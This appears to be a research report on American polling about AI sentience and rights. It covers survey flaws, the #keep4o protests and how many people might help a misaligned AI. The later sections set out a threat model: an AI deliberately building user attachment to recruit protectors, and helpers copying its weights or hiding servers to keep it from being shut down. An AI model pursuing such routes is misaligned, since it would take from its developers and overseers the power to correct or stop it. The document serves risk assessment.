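General attitudes to AI have worsened since the last AIMS round. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of US adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Only 9% said it does more good than harm. Greater familiarity does not seem to have made Americans like AI more. The share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

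Young adults have changed the most. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, also found young adults more sceptical than older ones about what AI will do over the next 20 years, while older adults were more often unsure.

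The age group most likely to support AI rights is also the most hostile to AI. One explanation is that different young people hold these views. In the 2026 polls, 21% of this age group supported eventual rights and 47% saw more harm than good in AI, so the two groups need not overlap at all. The split between sympathy and fear in AIMS suggests that they overlap less than chance would produce.

Another explanation is that young people's anger is mostly about companies. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. A person who thinks technology firms exploit their users and workers can easily believe that they would exploit a sentient machine too. Such a person might say both that AI does more harm than good and that it needs protection, and might be more open than most to an AI that complained about its owner.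 The polls don't show how many people think this way, because no pollster has asked the same respondents both questions.

It's not yet clear whether the cooling has reduced young people's support for AI rights. The 21% figure is from June 2026, but The Center Square has no earlier poll to compare it with. The AIMS finding that younger people are more likely to call AI sentient predates the cooling.

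### Forecasts of what the public will believe

If younger generations keep their present views as they age, belief in AI sentience will rise as they replace older ones. People aged 55 and over make up about 38% of US adults. If they were replaced by people who answer as under-35s did in AIMS, which would take several decades, the share of believers in that age group would rise by about 15 points and the national figure by about 6. Nobody can tell from surveys that cover only three years whether young people will grow more sceptical with age.

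Faster change would have to come from AI itself, which many AIMS respondents expect to become sentient. Excluding those who said this would never happen, their median guess at how long it would take fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 in 2023, although the drop was not statistically significant. If respondents held to their 2023 guesses, the share who believe sentient AI exists would have to rise by about 2028 from under a fifth to something like half of those who think it possible. More likely, people will keep putting the date off, as they have with other predicted technologies.

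*Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, found that respondents expect digital minds to claim widely that they are conscious and have rights. They also expect substantial, lasting disagreement in society over whether such minds exist and what interests they have. Their median forecast was that 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds, nearly three times the share of American voters who chose eventual rights in June 2026. The comparison is loose because the experts were asked to imagine a world in which digital minds exist, while the voters were thinking of the present one.

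Judging by the American polls, disagreement over AI sentience would at first be mainly between age groups, and both parties would be split. Families might argue about it before Congress did. It could also divide people who regard AI as a companion from those who regard it as a threat, since those attitudes already diverge. A government that wanted to switch off a widely loved system would then face opposition mainly from the system's users, who could number in the millions even if they were a small share of the population.

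## How many of these answers are settled opinions

Many of the people who tell pollsters that AI is sentient, or that it should have rights, may have had no view until a questionnaire asked for one, whereas someone who would fight to keep a companion chatbot running must already care about it. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer made up on the spot by someone who has never considered the question. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea well known in the 1960s, after noticing that many Americans changed their answers to the same policy question from one interview to the next, in no clear direction.

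A non-attitude may reflect a recent headline, a half-remembered film or the wording of the question, even though the respondent isn't lying. It can change as soon as any of these does, and it is a poor guide to what they would do.

The large "not sure" shares suggest that many people have no settled opinion on this subject. In late 2024, 38% of AIMS respondents weren't sure whether sentient AI existed. In 2023, 36.1% of those aged 18 to 35 chose "not sure", nearly as many as the 41.4% of those aged 55 and over. Other people with no view probably chose "yes" or "no" because it felt more helpful, and the data can't distinguish them from people who meant their answer.

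The forecasts in the 2023 AIMS supplement are another sign that many of these answers are not settled opinions. The median forecast was two years for artificial general intelligence and five for human-level AI, though people in the field often use the two terms for much the same thing. The median was also five years for superintelligence, which means something far more capable. The survey's glossary did not define any of the three terms, and many respondents were probably reacting to how the words sounded.

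### Agreeing, skipping and misreading

People tend to give a positive answer when they have no opinion or find a question confusing. Pollsters call this acquiescence bias. Agree-disagree statements, which make up much of AIMS, are known to be prone to it. AIMS respondents also see "strongly agree" at the top of the list, and inattentive people tend to choose from the top.

The 2023 supplement gives a rough idea of how much people's tendency to agree with any statement could matter. Among people with an opinion, 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Another question asked about the pace of AI development: 48.9% said it was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% weren't sure. Leaving out the unsure, 60% thought it was too fast, about 11 points less than the support for slowing it down. Some people may want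 strict rules whatever the pace, but part of the gap probably comes from the tendency to agree.

The way AIMS reports agreement raises the figures further, because the team divides the number who agree by the number who gave an opinion. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 320 agree that sentient AIs should have legal rights, 530 disagree and 150 have no opinion. AIMS would report support as 320/850, or 37.6%, although 32% of everyone asked agreed. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the 37.7% that AIMS found in 2023. If a share *n* of respondents has no opinion, multiplying the published figure by (1 − *n*) gives the share of the whole sample that agreed.

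Excluding people without an opinion raises the percentages who agree and disagree in the same proportion. This assumes that those people would split like everyone else if they had to choose. That assumption is reasonable for predicting a referendum after a long campaign, but the resulting percentages overstate how many people hold each view now.

Undefined words are the other weak point. Anthis and colleagues defined "sentience" at the start of the survey and again on each page that used the word, but they left other important words undefined. In the supplement, 50.4% agreed that if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer, "We must respect their personhood". Martínez and Winter had found two years earlier that only a third of Americans thought sentient AI included any "persons" whose interests the law should protect. The samples differ, but the most likely explanation for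 the gap is that many people took "respect their personhood" to mean treating them decently.

### Bogus respondents

These errors all come from people who are trying to answer, but opt-in panels also attract people who only want the reward. The Pew Research Center looks for them by asking about things that are true of almost no one. In a 2022 experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents who said they were under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic.

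Such people can create a false news story. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew put the same statement to a panel it recruits at random by post, 3% of under-30s agreed. The opt-in figure was more than six times as high, on a question with the same agree-disagree form that AIMS uses.

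*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a larger test, which overlapped with the third AIMS wave and surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Nine per cent said they had received money in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker. In all, 18% made at least one of these four claims. On fifteen ordinary yes/no questions, 7% of adults said yes to ten or more, which is almost impossible if people answer honestly.

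Mercer also tested the effect of answer order on thirteen questions by reversing the answers for a random half of the sample. An answer gained 7 points on average when it came first instead of last. If the effect were the same in AIMS, its fixed order would inflate agreement by about half of that, or 3 to 4 points, compared with a survey that varied the order.

Screening helps only partly. After Pew removed respondents who failed a trap question, the share saying yes to ten or more questions fell from 7% to 1%, and the first-option effect fell from 7 points to 3. AIMS respondents had to pass one attention check. According to Mercer, many such checks miss most bogus respondents, so the AIMS samples could resemble Pew's sample either before or after screening.

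These people also distort comparisons between age groups, because they often claim to be young. In Pew's test, 10% of those who gave an age under 30 said yes to ten or more questions. Such answers could exaggerate the AIMS finding that younger people are more likely to think sentient AI exists.

### Programs that answer surveys

A newer worry is that the respondent may not be a person. In late 2025 Sean Westwood described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* an autonomous program he had built to fill in surveys. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

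The money makes this attractive. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* gives the example of a fraudster with five accounts, who would earn $30,000 a month if a program took 200 surveys a day on each at a dollar a survey. A member of Pew's own panel can't open a second account and would earn about $22 by cheating the same way.

How often this happens is disputed. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that can complete a survey when given the link still has to get into a panel, build up a believable history and avoid the checks for coordinated accounts. They argue that Westwood tested only whether the program could complete the survey, and that he did not release his code. Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but they are not neutral, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise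 it. The journal rejected their reply.

Pew classed only 1% of the written answers in its November 2024 survey as probably AI-generated, but those were easy to spot, so it may have missed subtler ones. The last AIMS wave took place in the same season, before programs that can operate a web browser had become as capable as they are now, so the risk of AI-generated answers will be greater in the next wave. Their effect on a survey about AI sentience is hard to predict, because a program's answer would depend on how its developers had trained it to talk about itself. Such programs could as easily add to the "no" and "not sure" answers as to the "yes" answers.

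### Correcting for people who always say yes

If the share of careless respondents were known, a simple formula could remove their effect. Suppose a share *f* of the sample says yes to everything and the others answer sincerely. If the true share of believers is *t*, the observed share *o* is *f* + (1 − *f*) × *t*. Rearranging gives:

*t* = (*o* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If 170 of 1,000 people say that sentient AI exists, and 50 of the 1,000 always say yes, then 120 of the other 950 are believers, or 12.6%. If 100 always say yes, 70 of the other 900 are believers, or 7.8%. The table also applies the formula to other AIMS results.

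| Share who always say yes | Sentient AI exists (2024) | Legal rights for sentient AIs (2023) | Ban on sentient AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 37.7% | 66% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 34.4% | 64.2% |
| 7% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 30.8% | 62.2% |

The correction can halve the share of people who believe in sentient AI while barely changing support for a ban. That fits Pew's general advice that opt-in polls measure all adults' views on common questions reasonably well but measure rare views badly.

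But nobody has published a measurement of *f* for AIMS, so any value is an assumption. Pew's 7% comes from a different panel, which did not use the AIMS attention check. If that check worked as well as Pew's trap questions, *f* would be about 1%, and the 17% would fall only to about 16%.

Careless respondents don't all say "yes". In Pew's survey, respondents who gave nonsensical written answers favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points shortly after he had won. An earlier Pew study found that people who say yes regardless of the question claimed by large margins to have voted for Joe Biden, so careless respondents seem to pick the winner. If they clicked at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure", only a third of them would say "yes". Even if they made up 18% of the sample, they would add 6 points to the "yes" share, and the share among everyone else would be (17 − 6)/82, or 13.4%.

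The correction shrinks the age gap in AIMS from 15 points to about 8 if the share who always say yes (*f*) is 10% among under-35s and 2% among over-55s. The share who said that sentient AI exists falls from 25.6% to 17.3% among under-35s and from 10.7% to 8.9% among over-55s. The 2% is a guess, though Pew did find much weaker first-option effects among older respondents.

### The same questions on two panels

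The AIMS team itself ran the best test of how much its figures depend on the sample. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 1,099 people from their usual panels, which they call the Ipsos sample, and to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items.

| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
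|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: yes / no / not sure | 17 / 45 / 38% | 11 / 64 / 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes / no / not sure | 35 / 25 / 40% | 41 / 25 / 34% |
| Support a ban on sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Mind perception, average (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for AI, average (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Perceived threat from AI, average (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
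| Income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |

Besides the differences in the table, the Prolific respondents were more liberal and had more experience with AI. The obvious explanation for the different answers is that the samples contained different kinds of people.

The team tested that explanation with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how strongly each trait, such as age or income, goes with an answer, and then works out how big a gap the difference in traits should produce. For moral concern, the traits accounted for only 4.3% of the gap. For mind perception, the measured traits predicted that the Prolific average would be about 2 points higher, but the Ipsos average was 5 points higher, so something the team had not measured accounted for about 7 points. Adjusting the Prolific data for age, income or experience with AI would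 not make them match the Ipsos data.

Bogus respondents could explain the gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples in one row, but not in the others. If Prolific had none and a share *f* of the Ipsos sample always said yes, an *f* of 6.7% would be enough to raise the 11% on Prolific to the 17% in the Ipsos sample. That is close to the 7% in Pew's test. But the gap on the ban would require an *f* of about 21%, and more Prolific respondents than Ipsos respondents said that sentient AI was possible, whereas extra yea-sayers would have made the Ipsos figure higher.

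Among the attitudes in the table, the samples differ most in how many people said "no" or "not sure" about whether sentient AI exists. Even with no yea-sayers, about 48% of the Ipsos sample would have answered "no", compared with 64% on Prolific. More of the Prolific respondents seem to have made up their minds, which may be because they use AI more or because they take many academic surveys and have seen such questions before.

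Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as more representative of the country. It matches the census on education and income, while the Prolific sample does not, and they conclude that Prolific can't readily replace it. They add that the choice of panel could change the conclusions drawn for policy and advocacy. A message that persuades Prolific users might not persuade a more religious public.

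They are probably right about uncertainty. A panel with almost nobody who left school early and twice as many people who have talked to an AI is likely to understate how many Americans have no view. It is less clear that they are right about the 17%. Matching the census doesn't make people answer carefully, and a bogus respondent can claim whatever age and income the quota needs. According to Rothschild and colleagues, Prolific keeps lasting records of its participants and their past behaviour, which should make cheating harder. The known errors in panels like the Ipsos one mostly inflate the number of "yes" answers, and plausible corrections lower the 17% to between 8 and 16%. The true share who would say that sentient AI exists is therefore more likely to be near the Prolific figure of 11% than above 17%.

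Neither sample was random. The cheapest way to settle the matter would be to ask a panel like Pew's the three or four main AIMS questions.

### What happened to support for banning slaughterhouses

The Sentience Institute's 2017 survey on farming led to a similar argument. Of the 1,094 US adults surveyed, 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, 49% a ban on factory farming and 33% a ban on all animal farming, though only about 1% of Americans were vegetarian. 97% of respondents also agreed that eating meat was a personal choice and that nobody had the right to tell them otherwise.

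These figures, like the AIMS figures, exclude people without an opinion. When those people are included, support was 43% for a ban on slaughterhouses and 30%, rather than 33%, for a ban on animal farming. In later rounds, support for the slaughterhouse ban was 44.8% (2020) and 49.1% (2021).

F. Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, at Oklahoma State University, thought the result outrageous, repeated the question and also got 47%. They then asked the people who had agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed, and that they could not eat meat without them. Of the people asked, 27.1% said they hadn't known. If those people are not counted as supporters, support falls to 34%. More people had probably misunderstood, since it is embarrassing to admit to backing a ban without knowing what it would ban.

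Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports two surveys from 2022 that asked the question differently. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, were told what a slaughterhouse was, and saw an argument on each side. They could then support the proposal, oppose it or say they didn't know.

| Survey | Respondents | Support for banning slaughterhouses |
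|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, agree-disagree, 2017 / 2020 / 2021 | 1,094 in 2017 | 47 / 44.8 / 49.1% of those with an opinion |
| Norwood and Murray, same statement, 2018 | US adults | 47%, or 34% without those who had misunderstood |
| Rethink Priorities, arguments on both sides | 350 | 20.4% (range 11.0–34.7%) |
| Rethink Priorities, same, and explain your answer | 350 | 7.9% (range 4.3–14.0%) |
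| Rethink Priorities, second survey, same, and explain your answer | 2,698 | 15.7% (range 13.0–18.8%) |

In the largest of these surveys, 67.7% opposed the ban. The 20.4% and 7.9% figures come from small groups and have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so asking people to explain themselves may have made less difference than it seems. The drop from over 40% to below 21% is much too large to be noise.

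The Rethink Priorities survey changed several things at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. It recruited on Prolific, which the AIMS comparison shows can by itself lower support for a ban by 9 points. Few meat-eaters accept its argument for the ban, that killing animals is wrong, and an argument about cruelty might have persuaded more people. No wording is neutral, but the simple statement lets readers see at once what people agreed to.

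Repeating a survey with the same wording can show only that the wording reliably produces the answer. Rethink Priorities calls this a direct replication and contrasts it with a conceptual replication, which measures the same opinion by another method. The slaughterhouse finding held up in several direct replications but failed a conceptual one. So three AIMS waves with similar results don't by themselves show that a large minority of Americans wants AI to have legal rights.

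The comparison also suggests how people might answer a more demanding question about AI. Excluding the undecided, support was 24.5% in the first Rethink Priorities group and 18.8% in the large survey, which is 52% and 40% of the Sentience Institute's 47%. If support for legal rights for AIs in general shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 27% to between 11% and 14%. In June 2026, when voters had to choose between AI rights and human control, 12.5% of those who made a choice picked rights. The match may be a coincidence, since farming and AI are very different subjects, but it is what one would expect if agree-disagree statements roughly double support for radical proposals.

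### Why AIMS is still worth using

The AIMS team preregistered each wave, so it couldn't search the 86 questions for striking answers and then claim to have been looking for them. One surprise came in 2021, when the median forecaster predicted that 24.4% would support a ban on sentient AI and 57.7% did. However, preregistration doesn't prevent acquiescence bias.

The answers also form patterns that careless clicking wouldn't produce. In 2023, as in 2021, respondents showed most moral concern for exact copies of human brains and least for video game characters. Human-like companion robots scored 3.34 out of 5, and cleaning robots 2.66. Respondents rated language models lower than AI in general for both reasoning and feeling. More people objected to torturing an AI than to reprogramming it, and specifying that the AI was sentient raised agreement by up to 19 points.

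These comparisons are still useful if the sample contains yea-sayers, who can badly distort the level of agreement with one item but only slightly shrink the gap between two. If a fraction *f* of respondents agree with everything, they add *f* to the observed share for every item. Subtracting one observed share from another cancels that *f* and leaves (1 − *f*) times the true difference. With an *f* of 10%, a true gap of 16.7 points shows up as 15.

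A few results put limits on how many careless people there could be. Only 2.5% said in 2023 that AI development was too slow. If careless respondents had spread themselves evenly over the four answers, they could have made up no more than 10% of the sample. When people gave a date for the arrival of sentient AI, 20.0% said it was already here, close to the 18.8% who answered "yes" to the direct question. The forecasting question had no "yes" to click. (It did offer an escape to anyone who didn't want to type a number, and had no "not sure" option, so the agreement isn't decisive.)

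Some opinions in AIMS also change little when the question is reframed. The 2023 supplement repeated a YouGov question about a six-month pause in AI development and found 69.1% in favour, compared with YouGov's 69%. YouGov's wording gave the arguments for a pause, but support was still 65.9% when the supplement rewrote the question from the critics' point of view. Nobody has published a similar test of the questions about rights or sentience, where opinions are probably less firm.

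Stable totals across waves are weaker evidence of settled opinions than they seem. If half the country answered by tossing a coin, every survey would find about the same percentage saying yes, but different people would say it each time. AIMS excludes anyone who has taken part before, so it can't show whether the same person would give the same answer twice. Converse's approach would show this by asking several hundred people whether any AI is sentient, asking them again a month later, and counting how many of those who said yes still do.

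## From poll answers to people who would act for an AI

Someone who gives a pollster the same answer twice may still never do anything about it. A misaligned AI would need people who act on its behalf knowing that it is an AI, and polls on AI sentience and AI rights count only opinions. The claim that a sizeable minority of the public would side with such an AI needs five premises:

1. A sizeable minority thinks that some AI is, or may be, sentient.
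2. These people want to protect it.
3. They would want to protect it even if it had deceived or harmed people.
4. They would act on that wish at some cost to themselves.
5. Their actions would help the AI.

Polls measure belief in AI sentience and the wish to protect AIs, though the figures vary a lot with the wording of the questions. No poll seems to have asked about an AI that has deceived or harmed anyone, and the nearest evidence is from experiments with fictional AIs. The evidence on action that takes effort or sacrifice is a study of a robot-rights petition and, more usefully, a protest movement that formed when OpenAI withdrew a popular model. That movement is also the best evidence on whether people who act for an AI can keep it running.

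### How many people hold both views

In late 2024, 17% of AIMS respondents said that sentient AI existed. Support for AI rights ranges from 11% to 38%, depending on the question. The relevant number is how many people hold both views, because someone who believes AI is sentient but doesn't want to protect it is unlikely to help it.

The two percentages limit how many people hold both views, but they don't determine the exact number. Suppose 17 of 100 people believe that sentient AI exists and 38 want AI to have rights. The overlap is 17 if all the believers want rights, and zero if they are all among the 62 who don't. In general, the overlap of two shares *a* and *b* is at most the smaller share and at least *a* + *b* − 100%, or zero if that is negative. Only 11% supported the strictest wording, so the overlap there is at most 11%.

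An overlap of zero is very unlikely, because it would mean that nobody who thinks sentient AI exists wants the law to protect it. If the two views were unrelated, 17% of the 38% would hold both, or 6.5% of adults. With the strict wording, it would be 17% of 11%, or 1.9%. The true overlap is probably higher, because earlier work summarised in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that people who see more mind in today's AI are also more likely to support AI rights.

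Pauketat and colleagues have put the raw AIMS answers from 2021 and 2023 online, so anyone with statistical software could take an afternoon to count the respondents who said yes to sentience and also agreed with legal rights for sentient AIs. Their description of the data doesn't include that count. The overlap can't be counted for the lower support figures, because the 27% comes from a separate AIMS sample and the 11% from another pollster's survey.

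Respondents who carelessly say yes to everything would badly inflate the count, because they land in both groups. If 7% of the 2023 sample did so, and the two views were unrelated among everyone else, the raw data would show an overlap of about 11%, but only 4 points of that would be people who meant both answers.

The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so each percentage point is about 2.65 million people.

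| Group | Share of adults | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Say that sentient AI exists | 17% | 45 million |
| Support AI rights, strictest wording | 11% | 29 million |
| Support legal rights for AI if it is sentient | 38% | 100 million |
| Both, if the views are unrelated, strictest wording | 1.9% | 5 million |
| Both, if the views are unrelated, "if sentient" wording | 6.5% | 17 million |
| Both, largest possible | 17% | 45 million |

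These numbers are rough. The 38% leaves out people with no opinion, the 11% describes registered voters, and correcting for bogus respondents could cut the 45 million to about 21 million.

### Protecting an AI that has deceived people

Survey statements about AI rights describe the AI as sentient or advanced and don't mention its past actions. Most respondents presumably imagine one that has done nothing wrong. A misaligned AI that needed human allies, however, might well have lied to its developers, and some of the people it approached would know about that.

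Manoli and her co-authors ran two experiments that come close to this case. In one, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble for the delays. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. People who read about the sabotage thought the assistant deserved less moral concern, and when the saboteur was a chatbot, they thought the same of chatbot assistants in general.

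The other experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal. Ezal's sabotage lowered people's concern for all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but didn't lower their concern for all humans when Ezal was a human. A misaligned AI would therefore lose potential sympathisers if it, or another AI, were exposed. But concern fell on average, so some people may not have changed their minds. The participants also had no history with Ezal, and someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year might forgive it much more.

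Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, measured which traits make people care about an AI. They showed 1,163 Americans pairs of invented AIs and asked which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. Each person judged 13 pairs, and the AIs' traits varied at random so the team could estimate each trait's effect. An AI that acted on moral judgments "to a great extent" was 24 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that didn't do so at all. The increase was 22 points for expressing emotions and 18 points for cooperating with humans.

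Ladak and colleagues conclude that people may give an AI the highest levels of concern only if it has good intentions. That counts against the premise that people would protect a deceiver, but only once they know. The experiment described how an AI behaves, and a deceptive AI could cooperate, talk about right and wrong, and express feelings for as long as it suited it. Two of the smaller effects are uncomfortable too. People were 12 points more likely to protect an AI that tries hard to avoid damage, and 11 points more likely to protect one that acts without human control. (They had to pick one AI from each pair, so the results can't show how many people thought that harming either would be wrong.)

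Sympathisers could also stay loyal by rejecting the accusation. The public would probably hear about an AI's deception from the company that built it, and 74% of Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A user who already thinks the company wants to get rid of his chatbot may see the news as an excuse to do so. A survey about such a deception would therefore need two questions, one that presents the deception as fact and one that presents it as the developer's claim.

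### Promising to sign and signing

Spence, Edwards and Edwards (2018), in *Attitudes, Prior Interaction, and Petitioner Credibility Predict Support*, found that it made no significant difference whether a person or a robot asked students to sign a petition on robot rights. Anthis and colleagues report that 46% of the 167 undergraduates said they would sign.

That 46% is higher than most poll figures for AI rights, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The 167 respondents were students, not a random sample of the public, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error between 7 and 8 points. According to the study's title, the petition was about *considering* the rights of robots, which commits a signer to little. The students also only said what they would do, and some might not sign a real petition if a future employer could find their names on it.

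Real petitions have drawn far fewer people than the polls suggest. In December 2021, Amber Pugh, an activist in Utah, celebrated her AI rights petition reaching 200 signatures (Pugh (2021), in *We hit 200 Signatures!!*). If 46% of American adults were willing to sign a petition like this, that would be more than 120 million people. Nearly all of them had never heard of Pugh's petition, so most of the gap comes from a lack of publicity, not insincere poll answers. A misaligned AI would also have difficulty reaching willing people, and it might have to do so without attracting attention.

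Researchers call the difference between stated views and conduct the attitude-behaviour gap. In the standard example, which Anthis and colleagues also use, people tell pollsters that they are very worried about their personal data but do little to protect it online. The gap matters less for voting. Anthis and colleagues point out that many people vote for recycling mandates although few recycle before the law requires it. If AI rights ever came to a ballot, mild supporters would count as much as passionate ones, so that route would not depend on the premise that people will make sacrifices for an AI. The gap would still matter for actions such as renting a server for an AI or copying it out of a company.

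### What GPT-4o's users did

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, from May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its place and removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting within hours, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days, or in less than 24 hours according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

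When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The previous October, the company had reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.1% of them chose GPT-4o, that would be 800,000 people, but the real number was lower because not every weekly user opens ChatGPT daily.

| Action | Count | Compared with 800,000 GPT-4o users |
|---|---|---|
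| Signed the petition to keep GPT-4o | 21,900 | 2.7% |
| Posted with #keep4o on X, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts | 0.8% |

If the actual number of daily GPT-4o users was half as large, the percentages would double. Either way, only a small fraction of the people still using the model signed a free petition that takes a minute, and some signers were probably former users. The petition drew about one signature for every 36,500 ChatGPT users.

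Paying customers had reported much stronger loyalty to GPT-4o. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, cites an October 2025 report in which 47% of them named access to GPT-4o as their main reason for subscribing. If one user in twenty pays, 47% of payers would be more than 2% of all users, over twenty times the share who were choosing GPT-4o on a typical day three months later. Some of these subscribers may have switched to newer models released in between. But people who say they pay mainly for one model and then mostly use another are a good example of the attitude-behaviour gap.

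The protesters also wanted different things. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) sorted 61,846 original posts with the hashtag by what they asked for. Of the 27,560 posts that made a clear demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 12% made a claim about rights and welfare, a category that covers the rights of humans and users as well as those of AI. Those 3,371 posts came from at most 3,371 accounts, and probably far fewer, since the average account posted about ten times. So few people publicly demanded something for the AI's own sake, even within a movement to save an AI. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and hasn't finished checking the results, so the percentages are provisional.

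An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named it and described its removal as a death. Posts complaining about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as the others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). These were mostly the user's own rights, as in one person's post, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

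A few people went further than posting. Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of these people, but building a substitute takes time and some skill, so it is better evidence of commitment than a signature. Others organised, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a campaign against OpenAI three days before GPT-4o's retirement.

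One petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), called on OpenAI to open-source the model. That would matter a lot if the model were dangerous, because once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy and the company can no longer switch it off. The people asking for this wanted to keep a companion, but a misaligned AI would benefit from the same request. Such requests were uncommon. Wu found that 976 posts, 3.5% of those with a clear demand, asked for long-term preservation or independent use.

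The case is also weak evidence about whether people stay loyal to an AI with known faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". A member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon. None of this ended the protests. Of the posts with a clear demand, 13% objected to the way people described GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or deluded. But excessive flattery is much less serious than sabotage, and nobody had accused GPT-4o of pursuing aims of its own.

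The first protests helped keep GPT-4o available for another six months, and OpenAI says the feedback shaped the personality of its later models. The second protests did not prevent its retirement in February, although posting on X peaked around then. By that time one user in a thousand chose GPT-4o, which made keeping it harder to justify, and OpenAI could point to newer models with some of the same warmth.

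Users became attached to GPT-4o through ordinary product design, and the model needed no plan to get this support. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. An AI that wanted protectors could create such attachment on purpose, and would probably be better at it.

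### An illustration of how far the numbers shrink

The overlap figures can be combined with guesses about the two premises that polls haven't measured. The guesses below are illustrations, not estimates, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that AI is sentient and want rights for it | 2% of adults, 5.3 million | 17% of adults, 45 million |
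| Would still protect it after it had deceived or harmed people | 1 in 20, leaving 265,000 | 1 in 2, leaving 22.5 million |
| Would act at real cost to themselves | 1 in 1,000, leaving 265 | 1 in 100, leaving 225,000 |

The low case starts from the overlap expected if the two views were unrelated and the strict wording were right. The high case uses the largest possible overlap. The GPT-4o petition is a rough guide to how many people would make a personal sacrifice. If about 3% of the remaining users signed it when signing required no sacrifice, 1% seems generous for an act that could get someone fired.

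The two results differ by a factor of 850. The belief and support figures contribute a factor of 8.5, and each of the two guesses contributes a factor of 10. A better poll on AI sentience would therefore narrow the range much less than a first poll on whether people would protect an AI that had lied.

The true number could fall outside the range of these two cases. The people who would forgive an AI for deceiving them are probably its most devoted supporters, so the table may understate the share of them willing to take risks. The table also leaves out everyone outside the United States, as well as people who would act without being sure that the AI is sentient. Some of the 38% who told AIMS that they weren't sure might hide a server in case the AI is sentient, and a committed successionist might do so without caring about its feelings. The number could also be lower, because many of the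 45 million may be bogus respondents.

### Why a few people might be enough

Even the low case includes 265 people, and some tasks need only one. The closest thing to a real example is Blake Lemoine, who lost his job at Google after speaking up for LaMDA. He only argued his case in public, and this did not benefit LaMDA. Copying the model out of the company would have been much more serious.

As another illustration, suppose that ten companies each have 200 employees who could copy an advanced model. If willing helpers were as common among those 2,000 people as in the rest of the country, we would expect one or two of them in the high case (one adult in about 1,200). In the low case (one in a million), the chance of even one would be about 1 in 500.

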